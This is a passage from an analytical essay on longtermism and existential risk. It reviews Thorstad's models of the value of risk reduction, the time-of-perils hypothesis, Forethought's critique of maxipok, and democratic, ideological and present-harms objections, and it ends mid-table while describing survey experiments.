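Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a model that Ord devised. Suppose each century of human life has the same value $v$, and humanity faces the same chance $r$ of extinction in every century. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand centuries if it is 0.1%.

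Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by $fr$. Survival brings the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it, which add up to $v/r$. The gain is therefore

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

If $r$ is 20% and $f$ is 10%, the risk falls to 18% and the gain is $0.1v$, a tenth of the value of one century. Cutting a 2% risk to 1.8% is worth the same. Removing a tenth of a large risk reduces the probability of catastrophe by more, but a more dangerous world also has less future to save, and the two effects cancel. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain only the value of one century.

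A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering the risk by $\Delta$ gains $\Delta v/r$, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $0.5v$ if the risk is 0.2% per century but only $0.005v$ if it is 20%. Arguing that the risk to humanity is high and will always stay high therefore weakens the case for reducing it. Ord had already made this point in *The Precipice* and noted that it runs against most people's intuitions.

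If ten billion people live in each century, $0.1v$ is still worth a billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. If AI accounts for half of a constant 20% risk, that spending lowers total risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth 50 million lives at $20 each, compared with about $4,000 to save a life with malaria nets. With Greaves and MacAskill's much lower figure of 0.1% for the risk from AI, the cost is $2,000 per life, which makes the spending only twice as cost-effective as nets. If the danger is permanent, safety work is therefore not millions of times better than ordinary charity, but it could still be a good use of money. *High risk, low reward* allows that some safety work might be worthwhile just for its benefits to people alive today.

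The constant $v$ is an obvious weakness, since later centuries could have more people with better lives. Thorstad tried several kinds of growth. Growth makes reducing risk more valuable, but far more so for optimists, who think the risk is low, than for pessimists. If the value of a century rises with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth $4.5v$, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth almost $50{,}000v$.

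A sudden jump in value would also help pessimists. One commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's 2022 forum version of the argument, pointed out that a civilisation using much of the Sun's energy might produce over a billion times as much value per century as ours does. If that happened next century and the risk stayed at 20% forever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about $80{,}000{,}000v$. Thorstad replied that he hadn't modelled this kind of growth. This seems to me the clearest case where reducing risk has astronomical value even if humanity never becomes safe, although it requires extraordinarily fast expansion, probably involving digital minds.

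### Correcting the published estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) examines longtermists' published estimates of how much reducing existential risk is worth. He thinks longtermists overstate how long a reduction in risk lasts, overlook other dangers, and assume that future populations will be as large as their environment can support.

Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives for a cut of one millionth of one percentage point assumes that the cut applies to the total risk over the next billion years. But people today mostly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps a few more. In Bostrom's Earth-bound scenario, with a billion people and a constant 20% risk per century, the same cut to this century's risk saves

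$$\frac{10^{-8} \times 10^{9}}{0.2} = 50\ \text{lives}$$

Thorstad also argues that the cut is larger than it sounds. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk must average less than about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%.

In the forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord answered that the intervention doesn't have to produce this enormous drop. Bostrom's argument needs only some chance that risk will fall that far for other reasons, and Ord thought one in a million would be enough. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so very low extinction rates do occur in nature. Another forum reader, Dan Keys, replied to Eevee and Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) with an example in which humanity has a 1%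 chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion. Raising the 1% to 1.01% adds exactly Bostrom's one in 100 million to the chance of a billion-year future.

Ord and Keys are right that the action and the later drop in risk are separate. Thorstad replied to Keys that somebody still has to explain why risk would fall when technology drives it and keeps advancing. He added that "assignments of probability are not arguments".

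The complaint about other dangers is easiest to see in a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. One of their three estimates of the danger implied a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If humanity also faces a 20% risk per century from all causes, most of those years would never be lived, and Thorstad's corrected cost is $7,100 to $20,000. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Leading global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

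These corrections depend heavily on the total risk. At 1% per century instead of 20%, the final figure is $1,800 to $5,000. Ord thought a million years was a sensible average even if most civilisations would end much sooner, because a 1-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus contributes 1.25 million years to that average by itself.

The last correction concerns population. Longtermists often estimate future population from how many people a place could support, rather than from how many children people will have, as demographers do. Births per woman worldwide fell from about five in 1965 to 2.3 in 2022, and many countries are well below the two or so needed to keep a population steady. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the rate settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no disaster intervenes. Total utilitarians would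 then value preventing extinction about as much as people who count only the living, because the lives lost would be a few times the present population of 8 billion rather than a million times.

Extrapolating today's birth rates for millennia is no safer than assuming that the population will stay at the most the planet can support. Thorstad considers whether the trend might reverse because some groups keep having large families or because technology makes raising children easier. He gives reasons to doubt both. Ord replied that what an environment can support is probably a better guide to the very long run than current growth rates, and that adding a chance of permanent decline would hardly change the average. If there is a 10% chance that the population stays near ten billion for a million years, the expected number of future lives is still at least $10^{13}$.

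Thorstad also recalculated the expected number of future lives with constant extinction risk and the original, large populations:

| Scenario | Original estimate | 20% risk per century | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | $10^{16}$ | $4 \times 10^{9}$ | $10^{11}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | $10^{14}$ | $4 \times 10^{10}$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^{13}$ |
| Solar system (Greaves and MacAskill) | $10^{27}$ | $4 \times 10^{19}$ | $10^{21}$ | $10^{22}$ |
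| Milky Way, biological humans (Greaves and MacAskill) | $10^{36}$ | $4 \times 10^{25}$ | $10^{27}$ | $10^{28}$ |

The corrections shrink Bostrom's Earth-bound future to less than the present population. The Milky Way figure falls by a factor of more than ten billion but is still astronomical. Even that figure is generous, because Thorstad spread the population evenly over time, as if humanity already occupied the galaxy, when it would first have to survive the journey. The table supports his criticism of cautious, Earth-bound estimates much better than it supports a general claim that the future is small.

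Ord objected to the word "mistakes", since Thorstad mostly replaces one set of forecasts with another and finds no error in the ethics or the arithmetic. The objection is fair, but the choice of forecasts can change the estimated value of reducing risk by a factor of a million, and the original papers gave readers little warning of this.

### A time of perils

People who think the current risk is high can avoid Thorstad's conclusion if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described technological civilisations as going through a "time of perils" in which they have the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period.

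Suppose risk is $r$ this century and then drops permanently to a lower level $r_s$. Survival now brings a future worth $v/r_s$, so cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ gains

$$\frac{f r v}{r_s} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.2 \times v}{0.0001} = 200v$$

when the later risk is 0.01% per century. That is 2,000 times the gain with constant risk. Higher risk today now makes the work more valuable, as most people would have expected in the first place.

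The gain shrinks quickly if the danger lasts. The table shows the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century. The figures come from *High risk, low reward*, except those in the one-century column, which follow from the formula above.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2v$ | $1.6v$ | $0.9v$ | $0.4v$ | $0.1v$ | $0.1v$ |
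| 0.1% | $20v$ | $16v$ | $8.3v$ | $2.8v$ | $0.4v$ | $0.1v$ |
| 0.01% | $200v$ | $160v$ | $82v$ | $26.9v$ | $3v$ | $0.1v$ |

Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead if they survive, should spend nearly everything on surviving. If they face the same odds every day for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do on the first day, and might as well enjoy that day. Higher estimates of risk can also weaken the case for reducing it within a time of perils. If the danger lasts $N$ centuries, cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is most valuable when the risk is about $1/N$ per century. For a five-century danger that is 20%, and above that level, the higher someone thinks the risk is, the less they should value the work.

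### Why would the danger end?

Thorstad doubts the usual explanations of how humanity will become safer. Ord hopes humanity will become wiser and more united. But some countries already contain over 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world would multiply their reason to reduce global risks by at most twenty, and Thorstad thinks safety requires a far larger change. Others expect humanity to spread into space, where one disaster can't reach everyone. Space colonies would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimated the risk from all natural causes this century at one in ten thousand, compared with a total risk of one in six. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a superintelligence able to take over the Earth. Some forum readers thought Thorstad underrated colonies as protection against engineered diseases, which seems reasonable for a pathogen that causes symptoms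 before it can reach a colony.

The economic argument is better developed. In a 2020 model, Leopold Aschenbrenner assumes that producing consumer goods raises existential risk and producing safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a society that spends sensibly shifts workers and research into safety. Under some conditions in the model, risk rises and then falls towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

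Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but most pessimists blame technology rather than consumption for the risk. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since equipment for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would prefer others to pay, and pessimists themselves complain that the world spends far too little.

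### Aligned superintelligence as the way out

In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission for debates about superintelligence, since many people who fear AI also think that an aligned superintelligence is the most likely route to lasting safety.

In a 2022 comment reproduced on the EA Forum's page *Time of perils*, the researcher Carl Shulman wrote that he expects existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He argued that cheap detection and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases, aligned AI would block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. A reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* added that AI might be a one-off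 danger, because once humanity has a superintelligence on its side, a hostile AI built later would face an opponent of similar ability with a head start.

This is plausible, but being aligned is not enough. The physicist Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including easier ways of making dangerous technologies. An AI that obeys a terrorist is aligned with its user. He also thinks that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, ending the time of perils would require both solving alignment and controlling who uses superintelligence and for what. Shulman's AI police would provide that control, but only if somebody with good intentions set them up and nobody could later misuse them.

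The argument also changes the purpose of safety work, because if lasting safety depends on building an aligned superintelligence, preventing an AI catastrophe without ever building one might leave humanity exposed to other dangers indefinitely. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, made a similar point. The original case was that risky technology could destroy a vast future, and the repaired case also includes the claim that the same technology, used well, could remove nearly all other risks. People who doubt that superintelligence is possible have no reason to accept this addition, and the commenter thought many funders would find it unattractive.

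### How sure do critics have to be?

Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger, replies to Thorstad that the hypothesis doesn't have to be likely. He supposes there is only a 10% chance that a state of near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that people who prevent one catastrophe will survive long enough to reach it. Together these lower the value of preventing the catastrophe by a factor of 100, which makes little difference if the original estimate was something like $10^{52}$ lives.

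The simple model gives the same result on a smaller scale. Suppose risk is 20% this century, and is then equally likely to fall to 0.01% or stay at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about $100v$, half what it would be worth if risk were certain to fall. With only a 1% chance that risk falls, the cut is still worth about $2v$, twenty times what it would be worth if risk were certain to stay at 20%. Thorstad's conclusion therefore requires near-certainty that the danger won't pass soon. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an EA Forum critique of his work, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead as saying that it would be a mistake to be very confident either way about whether humanity will last a billion years.

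Uncertainty about whether risk will fall can help the longtermist case, but it is easy to confuse with uncertainty about how high a constant risk is, which doesn't help. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* warned against combining the risk of a dangerous world with the long future of a safe one. If humanity has an even chance of living in a world with a constant 20% risk per century or one with a constant 0.01% risk, the average risk this century is about 10%, and the average future for survivors is worth about $5{,}000v$. Multiplying these averages suggests that cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains $50v$. But the gain is $0.1v in either world, so it is $0.1v$ overall. Reducing risk has astronomical value only if there is a real chance that the *same* world is dangerous now and safe later.

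Other readers argued that constant risk is implausible because a civilisation that survives for many centuries was probably safer than it feared. In the example just given, after ten centuries of survival the chance of being in the safe world would rise from 50% to about 90%. Survivors would therefore have good reason to expect a long future, but this doesn't make present safety work more valuable unless that work reduces a risk that really exists.

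Attitudes to fanaticism also affect how small a chance of lasting safety is worth acting on. Anyone who gives aligned superintelligence a 50% chance of ending the danger doesn't need to appeal to tiny probabilities. Bentham's Bulldog, by contrast, appeals to one-in-a-trillion chances of exponentially growing populations, and even to infinite value. Ord seems more cautious. He suggested that a better criticism than Thorstad's might accept the longtermists' expected values but question whether people should act on them, since so much of that value comes from unlikely, extremely long futures.

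### Is avoiding catastrophe all that matters?

Thorstad's criticism concerns the length of the future, while researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, have focused on its quality. They criticise maxipok, the policy of maximising the chance of avoiding catastrophe, because futures without a catastrophe could still differ enormously in how good they are. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) keeps the longtermist view that the far future matters most, but argues that maxipok can still be the wrong policy.

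The paper distinguishes between making catastrophe less likely and making a surviving civilisation better, and maxipok ignores the second benefit. In its main example, terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone with advanced biological weapons. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also reduce cultural diversity and fix in place a more authoritarian society, making all later centuries 5% worse. If a good future is worth 100, refusing the government is worth 99 in expectation and accepting it is worth 95, yet maxipok favours accepting it. If the chance of extinction were 10%, refusing would be worth only 90, and the world government would be better despite its harms. Many people put the risk from AI near that level, so the example doesn't show that strong measures against AI would do more harm than good.

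Maxipok would be a good rule if almost every future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, and nothing people did could produce a future in between. The paper calls this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom has defended something like it by suggesting that any sufficiently good civilisation might move towards the best form of society over time. The paper gives reasons to doubt this. An immortal dictator might work out what is morally best and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments for fear of being persuaded.

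Someone could also defend Dichotomy by arguing that value has an upper limit. A flourishing society of a hundred billion people might already be close to that limit, so any surviving civilization that did reasonably well would be too. But it is hard to believe that badness has a similar limit, because a world of extreme suffering seems much worse if it is ten times bigger. If value has an upper limit but no lower one, even a minuscule chance of a vast, terrible future could make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Promoting extinction might then be the best policy, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

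Another defence is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other. If so, a civilisation that doesn't pursue it achieves practically nothing by comparison. The paper doesn't settle whether this is true. Some people describe moments of joy for which they would give up years of ordinary life, but most people Forethought's researchers asked wouldn't accept an even chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Even if the claim is true, different groups might control different parts of space. If one group with a third of the resources used them in the best way and the others wasted theirs, the future would achieve about a third of its potential, which Dichotomy rules out.

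### Changes that last

A defender of maxipok can grant all this and reply that only catastrophes have lasting effects. Empires fall and values change, so a 5% improvement to society would probably fade within a few centuries, while extinction is permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that AI could make other changes permanent too. Digital systems can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and check that their goals haven't changed, so a government could use them to enforce a constitution indefinitely. Whoever first settles a distant star system might also be able to hold it against much stronger attackers. The paper puts the chance that something like this will permanently set humanity's course this century at least as high as the chance of human extinction.

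The reply has some force against longtermists who rely on a time of perils. Shulman's AI police, enforcing a treaty for billions of years, could also preserve a bad constitution for that long. It would be odd to count on such stability when calculating the benefits of survival but dismiss it when asking what kind of society will survive. Thorstad, who doubts that people can affect distant centuries, can consistently doubt that either the treaty or the constitution would last.

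The paper adds that if only extinction had lasting effects, longtermists would have to give up more than maxipok. An AI that killed all humans and built its own civilisation would leave Earth-originating intelligent life in existence, so preventing that takeover would no longer be a priority for someone who cares only about whether such life survives.

Instead of maxipok, the paper recommends working on what it calls grand challenges, events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Existential risks would still qualify, as would the legal rights of digital minds, the division of resources in space, and the balance of power between the countries and companies that develop advanced AI. The paper suggests preventing any single country or company from dominating, encouraging people to think about their values before they make permanent choices,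 and possibly delaying advanced AI to give them time.

This makes the goal more sensible but harder to measure. Most people can agree on what counts as human extinction, whereas what counts as a 5% improvement in civilisation depends on whose values are used. The measures that spread power or postpone irreversible decisions are easier to defend, because they don't require anyone to know in advance which society is best. For instance, the paper proposes that major treaties should need periodic renewal. A renewal clause in a treaty restricting superintelligence would keep an emergency power from becoming permanent by default, but it would also give governments a regular opportunity to drop the restrictions while the danger remained.

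## 2021 to 2025: objections about democracy, ideology and present harms

Thorstad and the Forethought researchers disputed longtermists' forecasts and priorities but shared much of their ethics. From 2021, other critics objected to longtermist thinking itself. Some said a small group was choosing values for everyone, or that those values could excuse terrible acts. Others said talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

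### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe?

The complaint about democracy came from two researchers inside the field, Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, who worked at a similar centre in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) accept that human extinction is worth studying. They object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines total utilitarianism and strong longtermism with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to become more than human.

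Under Bostrom's 2013 classification, a nuclear war that soon kills everybody is an existential catastrophe, and so is a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years but invent little. Both qualify because humanity never reaches the highest level of technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would group the two together. Bostrom's own estimates make it hard for him to reply that one is much worse than the other, because the billion years would contain about $10^{16}$ lives out of a possible $10^{52}$, a tiny share of the total.

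Few people hold the values behind this classification. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. A 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members received 760 responses, 90% of them from men. Yet the field was gaining influence. The UN Secretary-General had used the idea of existential risk in a report, Boris Johnson had cited Ord while prime minister, and by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI.

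Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that none of this shows that the values are wrong. They argue that relying on one unusual moral view is dangerous when nobody knows which view is right and everyone will bear the consequences.

Ord wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a very low level first, and then to hold a "Long Reflection" about what to do with the future. But he defines existential risk as a threat to humanity's potential, and Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can say what threatens that potential without some idea of what it is. A transhumanist might see slower technological progress as a grave risk, while someone else might see faster progress as one. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so the objection is much weaker against policies meant to keep people alive than against policies meant to secure a particular kind of future.

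### Emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp also worry about what governments might do to prevent human extinction. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act's provisions later supported mass surveillance. Fear of sudden nuclear war led the country to let the president alone order a launch. One study they cite compared natural disasters of similar severity and found more deaths where leaders had used more emergency provisions. The threat of extinction could justify more extreme measures than any of these.

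Cremer and Kemp's main example is Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom imagines a future invention that makes it easy for almost anyone to cause mass destruction, and considers what could prevent that. One possibility is a "freedom tag" that everyone would have to wear, with cameras and microphones that would let officials watch for trouble and send in police or drones. Some readers take this as a thought experiment. Cremer and Kemp reply that Bostrom published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, then promoted it in a TED talk and a magazine article.

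They think it vanishingly unlikely that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the odds of an intergalactic future. On Bostrom's figure of $10^{16}$ future lives, simple expected value recommends that trade whenever it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in ten million:

$$\frac{10^{9}\ \text{deaths}}{10^{16}\ \text{future lives}} = 10^{-7}$$

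Few longtermists would endorse the policy either, but to reject it they would have to appeal to something outside the sum, such as a right not to be killed. Cremer and Kemp want voters to be able to block the policy even if the experts fail to.

### Remedies and replies

Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers study the likelihood of disasters separately from the questions of how bad extinction would be and which societies are worth having. They also want researchers to state their moral assumptions and to borrow from climate science and disaster research, where analysts assess how dangerous a hazard is, how exposed and vulnerable people are, and what harm the response might do. They say the field should recruit people with more varied backgrounds and put its policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies and then to a wider public for approval.

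They support the last two proposals with a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a less diverse group whose members are individually better. Everyone in that model is trying to score well on the same measure, so it is a decent argument for bringing more kinds of people into forecasting, but not much help when people disagree about what to value.

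The best reply to the charge of being unrepresentative is that people specialise. Governments and charities already spend nearly all their money on people now alive, so a small group arguing for future generations, who can't sit in a citizens' assembly, could make the overall balance fairer even if its members all think alike. The description also doesn't fit everyone in the field, since some people came from public health and see extinction as the extreme case of ordinary risk. This is a good defence of a research programme or a private donation, but a poor one of a surveillance system or a permanent ban, which would bind people who never accepted the values behind it.

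In 2021 Cremer and Kemp complained that existential-risk scholars rarely asked how to stop a dangerous technology, and that Ord recommended research on aligned AI instead of a moratorium. This part of their critique has dated, since in 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause and Yudkowsky for an indefinite one. However, a serious ban needs enforcement, which could bring back the surveillance that Cremer and Kemp fear. They cite the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification as evidence that states can give up a technology. That precedent is encouraging, but weather weapons were probably easy to give up because they never promised anything like the profits or military power that governments expect from AI.

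Their principle also applies to AI companies. If the people who bear a risk should decide whether to take it, a company that builds superintelligence without asking them is at least as undemocratic as a philosopher who recommends a treaty.

In a forum post about *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish, and that people had worried about losing funding. This is one side's account, but it illustrates why researchers in any field that depends on a few donors have a reason to avoid criticising the donors' favourite assumptions.

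### Could a vast future excuse present harm?

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who had once written a book defending longtermism, made a harsher accusation in two essays in 2021. In *Against longtermism*, which shares its title with Masrani's essay, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in *Current Affairs*, opens with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to existential-risk research, that climate change won't be an existential risk unless it runs out of control. In a passage about the Holocaust in the same essay, Torres argues that longtermists trivialise past atrocities and give themselves a "moral excuse" to dismiss future ones.

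The worry is that if good ends can justify harmful means, and the end is a future with $10^{58}$ happy people, hardly any harm to 8 billion people could outweigh it. Torres had some evidence for this worry, because Bostrom had described history's worst disasters as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig in 2023, Torres gives an example concerning nuclear war. Torres reports that somebody asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent advanced AI. Yudkowsky answered that there should be enough survivors to sustain a population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

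Someone could give that answer because they believe catastrophe is nearly certain or because they count future lives. Suppose a government could stop an AI catastrophe only by fighting a war that would kill 7 of the 8 billion people alive. If the AI would otherwise certainly kill everyone, the war saves a billion living people, which is enough to prefer it without counting future generations. If the chance of catastrophe is only 10%, the AI would cause 800 million deaths in expectation, and a person who counts only the living would refuse the war. A total utilitarian would still accept it, provided the survivors recovered, because a tenth of $10^{16}$ future lives vastly exceeds 7 billion. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is close to certain, so he could defend his answer without longtermism, but his mention of the stars suggests that he wasn't relying on that belief alone. At the lower probabilities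 that most experts give, Torres is right that the case for the war would depend on counting future lives.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan replies that Torres is really objecting to moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments, and that Torres has little evidence that longtermists act on theirs. 80,000 Hours advises people against harmful jobs, and effective altruists condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud. Philosophers who discuss killing people to reduce extinction risk by a tiny amount mostly treat the conclusion as a paradox to avoid. Brennan argues for restraint because someone who becomes convinced that an atrocity is justified is far more likely to be mistaken than right. This resembles the utilitarian case for following tested rules.

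This is a good answer to the claim that longtermists are dangerous people, but it is less reassuring about the theory. Brennan admits that effective altruists struggle to name a principled point at which to stop following an argument that leads to terrible conclusions. Caring about future people is common, as Brennan says, and much of the case for limiting climate change depends on it. The problem is adding up their interests without any limit on what may be done to people alive now. A policy argument that leaves out Greaves and MacAskill's near-absolute constraints is open to Torres's objection.

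Brennan also claims that the real disagreement is factual and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it", but the essay's own example suggests otherwise. Brennan says that if Ord's figure of one in a thousand for climate change is right, a non-longtermist should perhaps give climate change somewhat more priority, while a longtermist should seriously consider temporarily banning aeroplanes. Both accept the same probability, so only their ethics can explain the difference.

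### TESCREAL and the link to eugenics

By 2023 Torres had widened the target. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres argued that seven overlapping ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broad, human-like abilities. The acronym TESCREAL combines their initials:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement
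- singularitarianism, the expectation that runaway technological progress will transform the world
- cosmism, the hope of merging with technology and spreading through space
- rationalism, here meaning the community around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Gebru and Torres trace this bundle back to eugenics through transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Earlier eugenicists had tried to control who had children, while a second wave in the 1990s hoped to improve people through genetic engineering. Gebru and Torres see the bundle as the leading example of this second wave. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal 2025), a summary of their paper, they also find the old prejudices in the present community, such as a preoccupation with IQ and support for the writer Charles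 Murray, whose work they call scientific racism. Torres had earlier publicised a racist email about intelligence that Bostrom sent to an extropian mailing list in the 1990s. Bostrom apologised, though Torres thinks he never withdrew the underlying claim. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes the possibility that less intellectually talented people will have more children.

This history doesn't show that the argument about extinction is unsound, because an argument's soundness depends on its premises and reasoning, not on who first made it. Some of the main ideas also have other sources. Turing and Good wrote about machines surpassing people before the extropians existed, and Parfit's comparison of wars doesn't rely on the idea of improving people.

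The history is more relevant where the calculations depend on judging which lives are better. Bostrom's largest estimates of future lives consist of digital minds, and some transhumanists expect posthuman lives to be far more valuable than ours. When people with a record of ranking humans by intelligence decide which future minds count most, outsiders have good reason to check their work. The same suspicion contributes to the charge that utilitarians would accept replacing humanity with something happier.

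Lumping the seven ideologies together also obscures differences between the people grouped under them. Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies as a "TESCREAList", a label that covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who regards faster development as a moral obligation. Torres says the two share a vision of a spacefaring, technologically transformed future and disagree about how to reach it. Brennan accepts that the label helps outsiders notice these shared assumptions. But many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and Torres often writes as though believing one of the ideas means believing them all.

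The label doesn't predict which policies a person will recommend. Brennan notes that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. On whether to build AGI, Torres is therefore closer to Yudkowsky than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen. Brennan adds that Torres can't easily condemn a treaty backed by military force without explaining how else to enforce a moratorium.

Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profits but says ideology is an equally important part of the explanation. That seems plausible for the early years, when Tallinn invested in DeepMind although it had little to sell, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. The claim is less convincing for the period since ChatGPT, when the commercial motive alone would probably have been enough.

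Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test a system built for a particular job against the requirements of that job. A system meant to do anything has no such list of requirements, so nobody can properly test it for safety, according to the abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Developers do test general models for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, but no set of tests covers every use. Anyone worried about extinction could accept this argument, and it supports Gebru and Torres's final recommendation to build well-defined systems for specific purposes.

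*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, accuses the movement to build AGI of talking about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. It argues that by promising to save the world from a future machine, companies can avoid questions about the workers they exploit and the unsafe products they already sell.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

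The editors of *Nature* made a similar complaint in June 2023, telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and disputes it. The risks the editors and others had in mind include biased decisions, misinformation, poor treatment of workers, and the loss of privacy to surveillance.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out the distraction argument formally. Its first premise is that discussing existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows logically, so the dispute is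 about whether the premises are true.

The paper finds little support for them. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. The paper grants that there could be some trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data may do nothing about existential risk. One of its seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that risk, though readers can check most of the evidence.

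A critic can avoid several of these replies by dropping the four effects and comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise:

1. Talk of extinction takes up some money, press coverage or legislators' time that would otherwise have gone to present harms.
2. It doesn't attract enough new money, coverage or time to make up the loss.
3. So present harms get less than they would have got without it.

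People tend to leave out the second premise. Suppose a parliament spends 10 hours a month on AI, all of it on present harms. If fear of extinction raises the total to 24 hours and half of that goes to extinction, present harms gain two hours. If the total rises only to 12 hours with the same split, they lose four. The share spent on extinction therefore doesn't show whether present harms gained or lost time.

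Even this version shows only that attention has moved. To call this shift a *distraction*, the critic must also argue that present harms deserved the attention more. Somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 10% will deny that, and the critic can't refute them by repeating that extinction is speculative. The critic therefore still needs an argument about how large the risk is.

### What the survey experiments found

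Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each person in the main treatment groups read five news headlines with short introductions about one subject, either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

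The table gives the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines compared with reading nothing, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
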